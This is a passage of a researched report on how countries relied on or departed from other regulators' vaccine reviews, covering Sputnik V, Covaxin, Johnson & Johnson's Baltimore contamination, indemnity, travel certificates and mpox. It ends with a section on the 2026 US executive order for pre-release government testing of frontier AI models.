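South Africa's regulator declined to authorize Sputnik V in October 2021 because of concern that it might raise men's risk of catching HIV. In earlier trials of an HIV vaccine that used the same carrier, adenovirus type 5, some groups of vaccinated men had caught HIV more often than men given a placebo. Nobody had shown that Sputnik V carried this risk, and WHO later listed CanSino's vaccine, which also uses adenovirus type 5. But South Africa has more people living with HIV than any other country, so the possible risk mattered more there than in Russia, and the regulator would not approve Sputnik V without evidence about it.

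WHO never listed Sputnik V. Its inspectors visited the Ufa plant several weeks after Anvisa's did and also reported sterility problems. By September 2021 WHO had put the application on hold until it could inspect again, and the war in Ukraine then delayed that inspection.

Sputnik V seems to have worked well. Vokó and colleagues studied 3.7 million vaccinated people in Hungary in the first half of 2021 and estimated that the vaccine was about 86% effective against infection and 98% effective against death from COVID-19. Both figures were slightly higher than Pfizer's, but Hungary gave the two vaccines to different groups of people, so the ranking is unreliable. Many of the 61 governments therefore probably approved a good vaccine, and Anvisa's refusal may have kept a useful one from some Brazilians. Anvisa could not have known this in April 2021, and the Hungarian study did not examine whether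 the batches meant for Brazil were sterile or contained replicating virus.

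## Covaxin and Johnson & Johnson: factory faults found after authorization

Before Anvisa sent inspectors to Russia, it had sent five to Bharat Biotech's Covaxin factory in Hyderabad, India. They inspected it from 1 to 5 March 2021 and found 29 faults. WHO's inspectors went there a year later, more than four months after WHO had listed Covaxin, and WHO then suspended supply of the vaccine through UN agencies. In the meantime, contamination had ruined millions of doses at a Baltimore plant that made the active ingredient for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Countries far from either factory had already authorized these vaccines and had to decide what to do with doses that might be faulty.

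### India's approval and Brazil's inspection

Bharat Biotech developed Covaxin with the state-funded Indian Council of Medical Research. Like the Sinopharm and Sinovac vaccines, it contains inactivated virus. A phase 3 trial with nearly 26,000 volunteers began in November 2020. Fortune (2021) reported that India's regulator approved the vaccine on 3 January 2021, before the trial was over. According to The Wire (2022), an Indian news site, even interim efficacy results were not available then. The government approved the vaccine in "clinical trial mode", a term that confused experts because nobody had used it before.

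The early approval made some Indians reluctant to take the vaccine. In July the company reported that Covaxin was 77.8% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, and by November India had given more than 100 million doses, according to Fortune (2021). So India had guessed right about efficacy. But a trial result applies to later doses only if the factory makes them match the doses used in the trial.

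Brazil's health ministry had ordered 20 million doses of Covaxin and asked Anvisa in March 2021 to allow their import. Anvisa could usually rely on factory inspections by other members of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, which it treated as equivalent to its own. The agency's president explained in *VOTO Nº 67/2021/SEI/GADIP-DP/ANVISA* (Barra Torres, 2021) that India did not belong to the scheme and that no member had inspected Bharat Biotech's plant. Anvisa therefore had to inspect the plant itself.

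Its inspectors classed three of the faults as critical, 12 as major and 14 as minor. Campos (2021), in *VOTO Nº 99/2021/SEI/DIRE5/ANVISA*, singled out four problems:

- **Potency.** The company set the dose by total protein and did not measure the antigen, the part of the vaccine that triggers immunity. Doses could therefore vary in strength and differ from those in the trial.
- **Inactivation.** The company had not validated its test for whether all the virus was dead, so live coronavirus might have remained in the vaccine.
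- **Sterility.** The company did not take every precaution that an injectable product needs.
- **Purity.** Its controls could not ensure that impurities stayed at the level in the trial doses.

About six weeks into India's vaccination campaign, the company could not yet show with a validated test that the virus in its vaccine was dead, though Anvisa did not report finding live virus in any dose.

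Anvisa had no Indian review to rely on. The importer had supplied only the Indian authorization, which listed information the company still had to submit but contained no analysis of the vaccine. Anvisa also had trouble arranging a meeting with the Indian regulator, although the two had a cooperation agreement. Anvisa refused the import on 31 March.

Bharat Biotech accepted the findings and promised to correct everything by 30 July. It had satisfied Anvisa's inspectors by 4 June, when they reported in *Parecer Técnico da Vacina COVAXIN* (2021) that the company had added a specific potency test, validated its inactivation of the virus and adjusted its sterile filtration. They judged this from documents, apparently without a second visit. The same day, Mota (2021) supported imports under controlled conditions in *VOTO Nº 118/2021/SEI/DIRE4/ANVISA*, and the board allowed them. Brazil ended the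 purchase in July over alleged irregularities in the contract.

The refusal delayed Brazil's permission by about two months, and the company fixed the faults. Other buyers of Covaxin and people in India presumably got a better product as a result.

### A listing without a visit

WHO started receiving data on Covaxin in July 2021, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. It repeatedly asked the company for more information before listing the vaccine on 3 November. Covaxin was the eighth COVID-19 vaccine WHO had approved, according to UN News' *Indian COVID-19 vaccine receives WHO approval* (2021). WHO had checked the factory's standards only through a "desk assessment", a review of documents. The Wire Science's *Covaxin’s Manufacturing Practices Remain ‘Unacceptable’ Says WHO* (2022) says this was because the pandemic ruled out visits in early 2021.

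CIDRAP's *WHO green-lights India's COVID vaccine as global cases rise* (2021) reported that Bharat Biotech was expanding production towards a billion doses a year by the end of 2021. A manufacturer that expands so quickly may well have to change its equipment, batch sizes or suppliers, so the documents WHO had read could soon be out of date.

WHO's inspectors arrived on 14 March 2022, 131 days after the listing, and stayed until 22 March. On 1 April Bharat Biotech announced that it was slowing production because it expected less demand and needed to make upgrades that the pandemic had delayed. The next day WHO announced that it had suspended supply through UN agencies because of deficiencies in good manufacturing practice.

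WHO told The Wire Science (2022) that the company had made some changes after the listing and had not submitted them to the Indian regulator or WHO "for evaluation and validation". WHO's rules require manufacturers to report such changes. WHO also mentioned "gaps in the quality assurance mechanisms". It did not say what the changes were, or whether they alone had caused the suspension. An unnamed expert in vaccine manufacturing guessed that the company had wanted to get more doses out of the process or use less raw material.

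The company sent WHO a plan for corrections on 16 June, and WHO rejected it on 14 July. In August WHO still considered the factory's compliance unacceptable. Covaxin was the only one of the 11 vaccines then on the list whose supply WHO had suspended. A status table from WHO (2024) still marks it as suspended and records its removal from the list on 26 April 2024, without a reason. WHO removed AstraZeneca's vaccine a month earlier, so Covaxin's removal may have been unrelated to the factory.

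### "Take action as appropriate"

Between 13 and 18 countries had authorized Covaxin, depending on the count. In April 2022 they got a notice of about 180 words from WHO, *Suspension of supply of COVID-19 vaccine (COVAXIN®)* (2022). WHO recommended that countries using the vaccine "take action as appropriate". SABC News pointed out that WHO had not specified what the appropriate actions were. WHO also said in the notice that the vaccine was effective, that there were no safety concerns, and that the balance of risks and benefits had not changed. Neeta Sanghi, an expert in pharmaceutical supply chains, told The Wire Science that suspending a vaccine WHO considered safe and effective did not seem logical.

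WHO could stand by the old data on Covaxin and still refuse to buy new doses without contradicting itself. The evidence that the vaccine worked came from people who had already received it. Good manufacturing practice gives regulators a reason to believe that the next batch will be like the earlier ones. That reason is weaker if a company changes its process without telling anyone, even if nobody has found a bad dose.

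A health ministry that had Covaxin in stock needed to know whether to use it. If the vaccine was safe and effective, the ministry should presumably keep using it. But if WHO would not let UN agencies buy it, it was hard to see why it was good enough for the ministry's own clinics. WHO's notice referred countries that wanted to continue with other vaccines to advice from SAGE, WHO's vaccine panel. But judging by its title, the document cited in the notice was about assessing vaccines for listing, not about finishing a course with a different vaccine.

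WHO may not have known exactly when the unreported changes began, but even an approximate date would have helped ministries decide which doses to use, and it gave none. WHO's status table gives Covaxin a shelf life of nine months, so doses in stock in April 2022 could have been made as early as July 2021. If the changes began only after the listing in November 2021, doses made before the listing were unaffected, and a ministry that knew this could have used them and set the newer ones aside.

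When The Wire Science asked for details, WHO replied that disclosing them would breach confidentiality and that it normally shared such findings only with the company and the country's own regulator. Confidentiality is a weak reason for telling so little to the countries that relied on its listing. WHO's agreement with manufacturers already let it publish negative results, except for trade secrets and similar information. A year earlier, Anvisa had described potency and sterility problems at the same factory without revealing the vaccine's formula. WHO also publishes summaries of inspections when a site meets its standards, following a 2004 request from its member states to make inspection results public except for confidential information.

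India's regulator could have informed the public. It was the regulator of record for Covaxin, WHO had told it about the inspection in advance, and WHO said it had sent the regulator the findings. Yet the regulator made no public statement after the suspension. When the journalist Priyanka Pulla requested the inspection report under India's freedom of information law, the regulator answered that no specific information was available. Amar Jesani, the editor of the *Indian Journal of Medical Ethics*, thought the regulator had owed an explanation, above all to the Indians who had received the vaccine.

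According to ThePrint, Bharat Biotech defended itself by repeating WHO's statement that the vaccine was effective and raised no safety concern. The company also said it had agreed on the planned improvements with the inspectors.

### Contamination in Baltimore

The other factory belonged to Emergent BioSolutions, an American company that made the active ingredient of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The vaccine is also called Janssen, after the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. Other plants, including one run by Aspen in Gqeberha, South Africa, turned the ingredient into finished doses.

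US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors visited Emergent's Baltimore plant in February 2021. Just before they arrived, employees removed "hold tags" from some Johnson & Johnson batches that quality staff had held back, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022). Emergent did not tell federal officials about 15 million contaminated doses until six weeks later, according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*. MLO, a trade magazine for medical laboratories, reported that Johnson & Johnson's own quality checks had identified a batch of the ingredient that did not meet its standards. FDA ordered Emergent to stop production in April, and the plant restarted in August.

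The Democrats who wrote the congressional report were investigating a contract from the Trump administration, so they had a political interest in finding fault, but FDA's decisions about the batches support their general picture. Committee members had already questioned Emergent's executives in May 2021 about contamination and poor cleanliness (Eglovitch, 2021, *Legislators blast Emergent officials at House hearing*).

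On 11 June 2021 FDA announced that, after reviewing the plant's records and the manufacturer's quality tests, it had authorized two batches of the ingredient and found several others unsuitable. It was still reviewing the rest and had not yet authorized the plant itself. The two authorized batches were enough for about 10 million doses. The rejected ones would have made about 60 million, a figure that Health Policy Watch's *FDA Orders Some 60 Million Johnson & Johnson Vaccines Made by Emergent* took from The New York Times. Four days later FDA cleared a third batch, according to its *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* (2021).

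FDA also set a condition for exporting the cleared batches. Johnson & Johnson and Emergent had to let FDA give the receiving countries' regulators information about how Emergent had made the batches, under a confidentiality agreement. Foreign regulators could therefore see the information they needed without it becoming public.

### Two million doses in South Africa

South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, registered Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 31 March 2021, on the condition that the factories met good manufacturing practice in SAHPRA's own judgment. By June, about two million finished doses made with active ingredient from Baltimore were waiting at the Gqeberha plant.

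SAHPRA could not assess these doses without FDA's help, because the problem arose in a factory under American jurisdiction. WHO had listed the vaccine on 12 March with the European Medicines Agency as its regulator of record, so even a country that followed the listing closely would have needed information about the Baltimore factory from a different regulator. Before FDA's decision, SAHPRA said it had "insufficient information to approve specific batches" (Creamer Media, 2021).

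On 13 June, two days after FDA's announcement, SAHPRA (2021) stated that it had reviewed FDA's data and would not release vaccine made from the unsuitable batches. SABC News reported that this ruled out all two million doses of the single-dose vaccine at Gqeberha. South Africa would soon get about 300,000 doses from cleared batches instead. Johnson & Johnson said it was trying to find replacements elsewhere in its supply network.

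The lost doses may have been usable. Aspen's chief executive, Stephen Saad, said that FDA had found no contamination in the doses for South Africa and had ruled them out as a precaution, according to Daily Maverick. Aspen had filled the vials and so had an interest in saying this, but his account is consistent with FDA's public statement, in which the agency called the batches unsuitable without saying that each one was contaminated. A country with no other vaccine might reasonably have wanted to know how likely contamination was before giving up two million doses. SAHPRA at least had the data to consider that, and it made the decision itself.

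The table compares what FDA and WHO gave the countries that depended on them.

| | FDA on the Baltimore plant, June 2021 | WHO on Covaxin, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Doses covered | Separate decisions on individual batches | No batches or production dates |
| Advice on existing doses | Cleared batches usable, rejected ones not | "Take action as appropriate" |
| Details for foreign regulators | Data for SAHPRA, and a right to share data on exported batches | Findings only for the company and India's regulator |

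Even a ministry with nobody qualified to read the data could have followed FDA's decision by asking Johnson & Johnson which batches its doses came from. WHO's notice required more expertise, because its readers first had to work out what the risk was.

Part of the difference came from the two bodies' powers. FDA could demand an American plant's records and order it to stop production. WHO depended on the company's cooperation and could only stop UN agencies from buying. That explains why WHO might have known less about each batch, but not why it withheld its description of the fault from the governments using the vaccine.

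### Was late inspection a fair price for speed?

There is a reasonable case for listing a vaccine before inspecting its factory, because people were dying, travel was difficult, and a document review could begin at once. Nobody has shown that a faulty dose of Covaxin harmed anyone, and a vaccine with 77.8% efficacy would have been valuable to a country that had no other vaccine.

WHO had less excuse, though, for listing Covaxin without inspecting its factory than it did in early 2021. Its inspectors had visited Sinopharm's and Sinovac's plants before those listings, reaching Sinovac's in February 2021, and Anvisa had managed to reach Hyderabad the following month. The March 2022 inspection lasted nine days and WHO's review took about four months, so WHO could have inspected the factory during the review without necessarily delaying the listing. It had already approved seven other COVID-19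 vaccines, so a few weeks' delay would have done less harm than it would have for the first. Anvisa had also publicly reported critical faults at the same plant. The company had corrected them on paper, but the findings were still a good reason to inspect the factory.

WHO was stricter with a later Indian vaccine, Corbevax. A WHO inspection report shows that inspectors visited the manufacturer, Biological E, in March 2022, the same month they visited Bharat Biotech, but WHO did not list Corbevax until January 2024. The comparison is not entirely fair, because by then the emergency was over and WHO could wait.

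An earlier visit would not have solved the whole problem, because inspectors visiting Hyderabad in September 2021 could not have seen changes the company made after November. They might have noticed weak quality controls and warned that the company was not equipped to manage such changes, but WHO has never published enough to show whether those weaknesses existed then.

The Baltimore plant also shows how much even capable regulators can miss. FDA inspectors visited in February 2021 and did not find the problems that employees had hidden. SAHPRA had agreed to take doses from the batches FDA had cleared, but in June it said it would accept nothing more from the plant until it had inspected it. SAHPRA and the European regulator then took part remotely in a joint inspection, with only the Canadian regulator on site. On 22 November 2021, SAHPRA (2021) announced that all three had found the plant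 compliant. Yet Emergent later had to mark for destruction another 135 million doses made in the months around that approval, from August 2021 to February 2022, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022). That brought the total to 525 million.

No contaminated doses from Baltimore reached the public, according to KFF Health News. Checks on individual batches probably did more to prevent this than inspections did. Johnson & Johnson tested the ingredient, and FDA decided separately which batches could be used. For equivalent protection, a country relying on someone else's review would have needed a record of which batches it had received and a reviewer that would tell it promptly when the process used to make them changed.

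WHO could thus have defended listing Covaxin before an inspection if it had scheduled the visit for the following weeks and warned users that it had not yet inspected the factory. Instead, it did not inspect the factory until March 2022. If the company was using the changed process by the end of 2021, it could have shipped doses for several months that were made in a way neither WHO nor India's regulator had assessed, and the countries receiving them could not have identified them.

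## What a WHO listing did not settle: liability, travel and later mpox purchases

In April 2021, as infections surged, India opened a fast route for vaccines that WHO or one of a few trusted regulators had already cleared. By late July no doses had arrived through it. India was willing to rely on other regulators' findings, but it could not agree with the American manufacturers on who would pay if a vaccinated person sued, and a WHO listing did not settle that question. A listing also did not oblige any country to treat a visitor who had received a listed vaccine as vaccinated. Congo had a different problem in 2024, when its regulator had authorized two mpox vaccines but the agencies that buy for poor countries were still waiting for WHO.

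### India's three-day rule

According to the Press Information Bureau's *Union Health Ministry Issues Regulatory Pathways for foreign produced COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021), India's route for foreign-made vaccines covered any that WHO had listed or that the American, European, British or Japanese regulator had approved for restricted use. India's regulator would decide within three working days of receiving a complete application, then process the factory registration and import licence within another three.

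India kept some checks of its own. A government laboratory had to release every batch. The importer could then give the vaccine to only 100 people, and the regulator wanted seven days of safety data on them before it allowed wider use. Within 30 days of approval, the company also had to start a bridging trial, which tests whether results from elsewhere hold for the local population. The regulator would review the approval once it had the trial results.

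Watching 100 people for a week might reveal a spoiled shipment or a bad handling mistake, but not the rare harms that worried regulators by then. At the rate of anaphylaxis that American officials had first found after Pfizer's vaccine, the chance of seeing even one case among 100 people is about 1 in 450. India would still have depended on other countries' monitoring to detect anything rare.

The requirement for a bridging trial probably did more to put companies off. Pfizer had withdrawn an earlier application in February because India insisted on a local trial. By 22 May neither Pfizer, Moderna nor Johnson & Johnson had applied under the new rule, according to Cyprus Mail's *India and Pfizer seek to bridge dispute over vaccine indemnity* (2021), a Reuters report. Around the end of May, India dropped the local trial for vaccines that developed countries had approved.

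### Who pays if somebody sues

The companies also wanted indemnity, a government's promise to cover the cost of legal claims over a vaccine's side effects. Pfizer had obtained it in many countries, including Britain and the United States. A Pfizer spokeswoman quoted in Gulf Times' *India close to giving indemnity to foreign vaccine* said the company sought the same protection from every buyer. India had not given indemnity to any manufacturer, and an Indian official asked Reuters reporters Arora and O'Donnell, "Why should we sign it?"

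The talks were partly circular. One of the Reuters sources said Pfizer could not finalize a supply agreement, including the indemnity, until India authorized the vaccine. Pfizer had not applied for that authorization.

Moderna's case is clearer because India authorized its vaccine in June. The United States was preparing to donate doses through COVAX, but none had arrived by 28 July, according to *Legal wrangles hold up U.S. vaccine donations to India* (Arora and Das, 2021). Gavi told Arora and Das that a country had to sign an indemnity agreement with the manufacturer before it could receive doses, whether through COVAX or by direct purchase. Bangladesh, Bhutan and South Korea had received American donations in the meantime. Only 10% of Indian adults had received both doses of any vaccine.

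India had a practical reason to refuse indemnity. The Serum Institute, on which the country relied heavily, had told the government that any indemnity for foreign companies should cover Indian ones too. A concession to Pfizer could have made the state liable for hundreds of millions of Indian-made doses. Officials suggested that Indian partner companies carry the risk instead. Moderna's partner, Cipla, offered to take on some of it, but a government source said Moderna turned the offer down.

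By September India no longer needed the deal. Arora, Das and Ahmed (2021) reported that the government would not buy from Pfizer or Moderna, mainly because Indian factories were making three times as many doses as in April. The Indian vaccines were also much cheaper and easier to store. The health minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, later gave indemnity as the reason (PTI, *Govt kept same rules for Indian, foreign firms while procuring Covid vaccines*, 2023). Both explanations can be true, because indemnity mattered most between May and July, when India was desperate for vaccine, and price and local supply mattered more afterwards. Nobody has shown how many doses India would have received if it had signed in May, when rich countries were competing for the same factories' output.

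### COVAX's indemnity rule and its compensation scheme

In a November 2020 working draft, *Additional Information on Indemnification for COVAX AMC Participants* (2020), Gavi explained that manufacturers could not get normal liability insurance for such a large and fast rollout of new products. Every country participating in COVAX, rich or poor, would have to indemnify manufacturers, donors and distributors. This applied to vaccines that regulators had licensed as well as those they had authorized for emergency use.

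A government did not, however, have to cover losses from a company's wilful misconduct or gross negligence, or from a defect caused by the factory's failure to follow good manufacturing practice or the terms of its authorization. To use the exception for defects, a government would have needed to know what had gone wrong in the factory, and WHO kept that kind of detail from most users of Covaxin.

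Rich countries could presumably absorb the occasional court award. COVAX set up a no-fault compensation scheme for the 92 poorer economies whose doses donors paid for, so injured people there could claim without proving that anyone had done wrong. WHO signed the contract to run it on 17 February 2021, two days after listing AstraZeneca's vaccine, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy. A small levy on each dose paid for the scheme, and insurers provided up to $150 million of cover, as Intelligent Insurer's *Chubb, Marsh to drive vaccine comp programme for low income countries* reported.

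Gavi's *The COVAX No Fault Compensation Programme* (2021) describes how a claim worked. The injured person applied through a website, free of charge. A panel of nurses chosen by the claims administrator assessed the case, and a second panel, which included physicians, heard appeals. The payment followed a formula:

payment = GDP per person in the claimant's country × 12 × harm factor

The harm factor ran from 0.1 to 1.5, depending on how badly the injury impaired the person. In a country with a GDP of $1,000 per person, payments would range from $1,200 to $18,000. The same injuries would bring five times as much in a country five times richer. Gavi calls the formula generous and fair, but it helped design the scheme and so is not neutral.

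Anyone who accepted compensation gave up further claims over the injury. People could instead refuse it and go to court, and the government would then owe whatever the court awarded against the manufacturer. The scheme therefore made lawsuits less likely but didn't remove the government's liability. According to the 2020 draft, COVAX was still looking for a third party to pay such awards first and recover the money from the country later.

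A claimant also needed evidence linking the injury to the vaccine. This evidence was probably hardest to get where doctors lacked the brain scans and blood tests needed to diagnose the clots linked to the AstraZeneca vaccine.

The arrangement needed a government to sign it. COVAX had also set aside doses, called the Humanitarian Buffer, for aid agencies to give, and manufacturers wanted those agencies to indemnify them too. WHO, UNICEF, the Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières could not take on that liability. Sydow (2022) found that the buffer delivered nothing before November 2021, and by May 2022 it had supplied only the health ministries of Iran and Uganda. By then Gavi had persuaded the makers of seven vaccines to waive the demand for indemnity, but not Pfizer, AstraZeneca or Moderna.

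### Vaccinated at home, unvaccinated at the border

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/953*, adopted on 14 June 2021, created a digital COVID certificate to make travel within the bloc easier. It required member states to accept vaccines with an EU licence but let each state decide whether to accept a vaccine that only WHO had listed.

The European licence for AstraZeneca's vaccine covered doses sold as Vaxzevria, its European brand name, but not Covishield, the Serum Institute's version, according to a CNN report carried by MyJoyOnline. WHO had listed both on the same day, and COVAX had sent Covishield to much of Africa. The African Union objected on 28 June, according to Reuters' *African Union wants Covishield approved for EU COVID-19 certificate* (2021). Africa CDC and the African Union pointed out in the *Statement on Covishield and the European Union (EU) Digital COVID Certificate*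 that the EU had supported COVAX, which supplied these doses.

On 1 July, in WHO's *Joint COVAX Statement on the Equal Recognition of Vaccines* (2021), COVAX also asked all governments to accept anyone who had received a vaccine cleared by WHO or a stringent authority. It warned that accepting only some of these vaccines would "create a two-tier system". It said such rules were already undermining confidence in vaccines, but gave no figures.

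The EU's first concession was a statement. On 27 July, its delegation to the African Union and Africa CDC jointly said that Covishield met WHO's requirements, according to the *Joint statement* (2021) published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Each member state still set its own entry rules. By 20 October, India listed France and Germany among the countries that had agreed to recognize its vaccination certificates or exempted vaccinated Indians from restrictions, according to the Embassy of India, Dublin's *List of Countries from where travellers would need to follow additional measures* (2021).

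Britain's rules caused a sharper quarrel. In September 2021 Britain announced that from 4 October travellers vaccinated in India would have to isolate for ten days and take tests, even after two doses of Covishield. The Jersey Evening Post reported that India's foreign secretary, Harsh Vardhan Shringla, called this discriminatory and noted that India had supplied Britain with 5 million doses of the same vaccine at Britain's request. On 22 September Britain added Covishield to its accepted vaccines but left India off its list of 17 approved countries, so the isolation rule stayed, according to PTI's *Covishield added to UK travel advisory, but Indians to follow 'non-vaccinated' rules* (2021). The Quint's *What are the New Quarantine Rules For Indians Travelling to UK?* explained that Britain had still not approved the certificate India issued. By 20 October Britain, too, was on India's list.

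Critics accused rich states of asking poor ones to trust a WHO listing that they did not honour themselves. For Covishield, the charge was largely fair. The EU had some reason to treat the Indian-made vaccine separately from the version it had licensed, because a licence covers a vaccine as made in particular factories, and EMA was not the regulator of record for Covishield. But border officials, unlike regulators, only need to know whether a vaccinated traveller is less likely to bring in the virus. If WHO's review was good enough for Europe to help pay for Covishield's use in Africa, it is hard to see why it was not good enough for border checks. Britain's first position was even harder to defend, since it had obtained Covishield for its own use.

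COVAX's wider demand, that every country accept every listed vaccine, is more doubtful. A vaccine can deserve a listing largely because it prevents severe illness, as Sinovac's seemed to, but a country trying to keep infections out could reasonably want more. A listing also cannot show that a vaccination certificate is genuine, which Britain and India had to settle separately.

### Mpox: approved in America, unavailable in Congo

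Mpox is a viral disease that causes fever and painful skin lesions and can kill. Two smallpox vaccines also protect against it, MVA-BN from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic and LC16 from KM Biologics in Japan. When the disease spread worldwide in 2022, about 70 high- and middle-income countries used such vaccines within weeks. A new strain then drove an epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where most of the sick and dead were children.

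| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The American regulator approves MVA-BN |
| 2022 | Japan approves LC16 |
| 2023 | Bavarian Nordic first sends WHO data on MVA-BN |
| February 2024 | Congo's vaccine advisers recommend both vaccines for people at high risk |
| May to June 2024 | Congo's regulator authorizes them |
| 7 August | WHO's director-general starts the emergency listing process |
| 14 August | WHO declares an international emergency |
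| 5 September | The first 99,100 doses, an EU donation, reach Kinshasa |
| 13 September | WHO approves MVA-BN |
| October | Vaccination begins in Congo |

Accounts differ slightly on when Congo authorized the mpox vaccines MVA-BN and LC16. *Aligning Licensure and Recommended Use to Expedite Vaccine Access* (O'Hara and Halabi, 2026) dates the first authorization to May and the second to June. Michigan Public's *First doses of mpox vaccines arrive at the heart of Africa's outbreak* (2024), an NPR report, says Congo had authorized neither until 27 June.

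Even with an authorization, Congo could hardly afford MVA-BN, which cost about $100 a dose. Gavi had up to $500 million for mpox, but it and UNICEF normally bought only vaccines WHO had cleared, so Congo had to ask richer countries for donations. In *Why mpox vaccines are only just arriving in Africa after two years*, Rigby (2024) reported for Reuters that several health officials and scientists thought WHO could have started its process years earlier. In an article excerpted in Market Designer's *Why Mpox Vaccines Aren't Flowing to Africans in Desperate Need* (2024), Stephanie Nolen of The New York Times described the vaccines as trapped in a "byzantine" process. Blair Hanewall, who had managed work on WHO approvals at the Gates Foundation, told her that WHO was "painfully risk-averse".

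WHO answered that it had lacked enough data to begin in 2022 and had been working with the manufacturers since. It also argued that vaccines designed for smallpox needed scrutiny and that conditions in Central Africa differed from those in rich countries, according to Medical Brief's *Hope for Africa as WHO approves first mpox vaccine*. "We will not take shortcuts," said WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus.

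WHO approved MVA-BN while scientific doubts remained unresolved. Researchers had mostly studied mpox vaccines against the 2022 strain and among gay and bisexual men in rich countries. Nobody knew how well the vaccines worked against the new strain, and MVA-BN had no licence for children. WHO cleared it for adults, allowed doctors to give it to children "off-label", and put protection at 76% after one dose and 82% after two, as Big Molecule Watch's *WHO Prequalifies Bavarian Nordic's MVA-BN as First Vaccine Against Mpox* (2024) reported. WHO also asked for more data from different settings. It could have attached the same conditions to an earlier approval.

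WHO's review took 37 days from 7 August 2024 and ended in prequalification, its standing approval for UN purchases, instead of a temporary listing. Prequalification normally takes nine months, or three if WHO can use a trusted regulator's assessment, according to the workshop report *Immunization strategies to prevent malaria in pregnancy*. Most of the delay came before the review began. WHO says the file was incomplete until shortly before then, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company was slow to send data or WHO was slow to ask for it.

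WHO also showed that buyers did not have to wait for it to finish its review. On 23 August it let Gavi and UNICEF begin buying before it had approved any mpox vaccine, according to Reuters' *WHO allows partners to start mpox vaccine talks before approval* (2024). *Public health round-up* records that UNICEF issued its tender eight days later. This exception is the strongest point against the earlier delay, because WHO could have made it when Congo authorized the vaccines, or before.

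Congo's regulator also lost time. It acted three months or more after its own vaccine advisers had recommended the vaccines, and then, O'Hara and Halabi write, spent months disputing the terms of donations, including indemnity. They find its caution understandable, since foreign developers have often tested products in Africa without caring for people who were harmed, but they think it delayed vaccination when more experienced regulators had already approved both vaccines. Rigby reported that in late August the government had still not formally asked Gavi for vaccine. WHO approval in early 2024 would therefore not have been enough to get doses into Congolese clinics, though it might have prompted the regulator to move sooner and would have spared Congo from depending on donors. By the time Gavi's *How a new global vaccine stockpile will help* appeared, Gavi had helped deliver 1.23 million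 doses to affected countries.

That same autumn, Rwanda had an outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. Three days after the government declared the outbreak, Rwanda's regulator allowed the import of an experimental vaccine for a trial, without waiting for WHO. About 1,700 people received it. Congo could not simply have copied Rwanda's approach, because Rwanda had a stronger regulator, a far smaller outbreak and a developer willing to supply the doses.

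### New guidance for importing countries

WHO had meanwhile rewritten its advice to countries that import their vaccines. According to Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues, WHO's *Guidelines on regulatory preparedness for human pandemic influenza vaccines* and the advice it developed for non-producing countries after the 2009 influenza pandemic covered only influenza. A regulator that had followed them therefore had a plan for influenza when the coronavirus arrived.

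The replacement, WHO's *Guidelines on regulatory preparedness for the oversight of pandemic or other emergency*, covers vaccines against any disease that causes a large outbreak, and cites Ebola, Zika and cholera as well as new coronaviruses. It deals with the oversight of emergency vaccines, not only their licensing. WHO's expert committee adopted it in 2023, and WHO published it in 2024.

That should help a regulator prepare its own decision, but it does not bind manufacturers that want indemnity, border officials, or agencies whose purchasing rules require WHO's approval. Those rules mattered again in 2026, during an outbreak of the Bundibugyo species of Ebola virus that had killed 2,186 people in Congo by 12 August. WHO had a stockpile of a vaccine against another Ebola species but, O'Hara and Halabi report, had not released it for joint purchasing because no randomized trial had shown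 that it worked against Bundibugyo. WHO had a better reason to hold back than it had with mpox, since no regulator had approved any vaccine for Bundibugyo. O'Hara and Halabi want affected countries to assess candidate vaccines themselves, or rely on a stronger regulator in the region, so that they can accept donations or buy directly without WHO's approval.

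## The United States review of new AI models in 2026

A government that wanted to rely on another country's review of a new frontier model would probably turn first to the United States. The leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are all American, and the US government can see their models before other governments do. In June 2026 the Trump administration set up a system for examining such models before release. Ten days later it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreigner's access to two of its frontier models. The administration has published almost nothing about what its testers found.

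### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of how capable AI models are at cyber operations, and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to "covered frontier models", those that pass a threshold on the benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, decides which models pass.

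Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help select "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. A leaked earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

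Under the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as a wait before public release. The public may therefore wait longer, as may any foreign government that is not a partner. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that hands over a model for only three days still fully complies. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned that reviews might be too short to identify some risks and that major developers might decline to take part.

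The order gives the government no power to approve or block a release, and it rules out any reading that would authorize a mandatory licence. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a licence without a statute, and that the courts would have stopped an attempt.

### Who tests, and what they test

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, so calling the framework final may have been premature.

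Outsiders know the contents mainly from people at those briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. This is sensible because test results for an early version may not apply to the released one.

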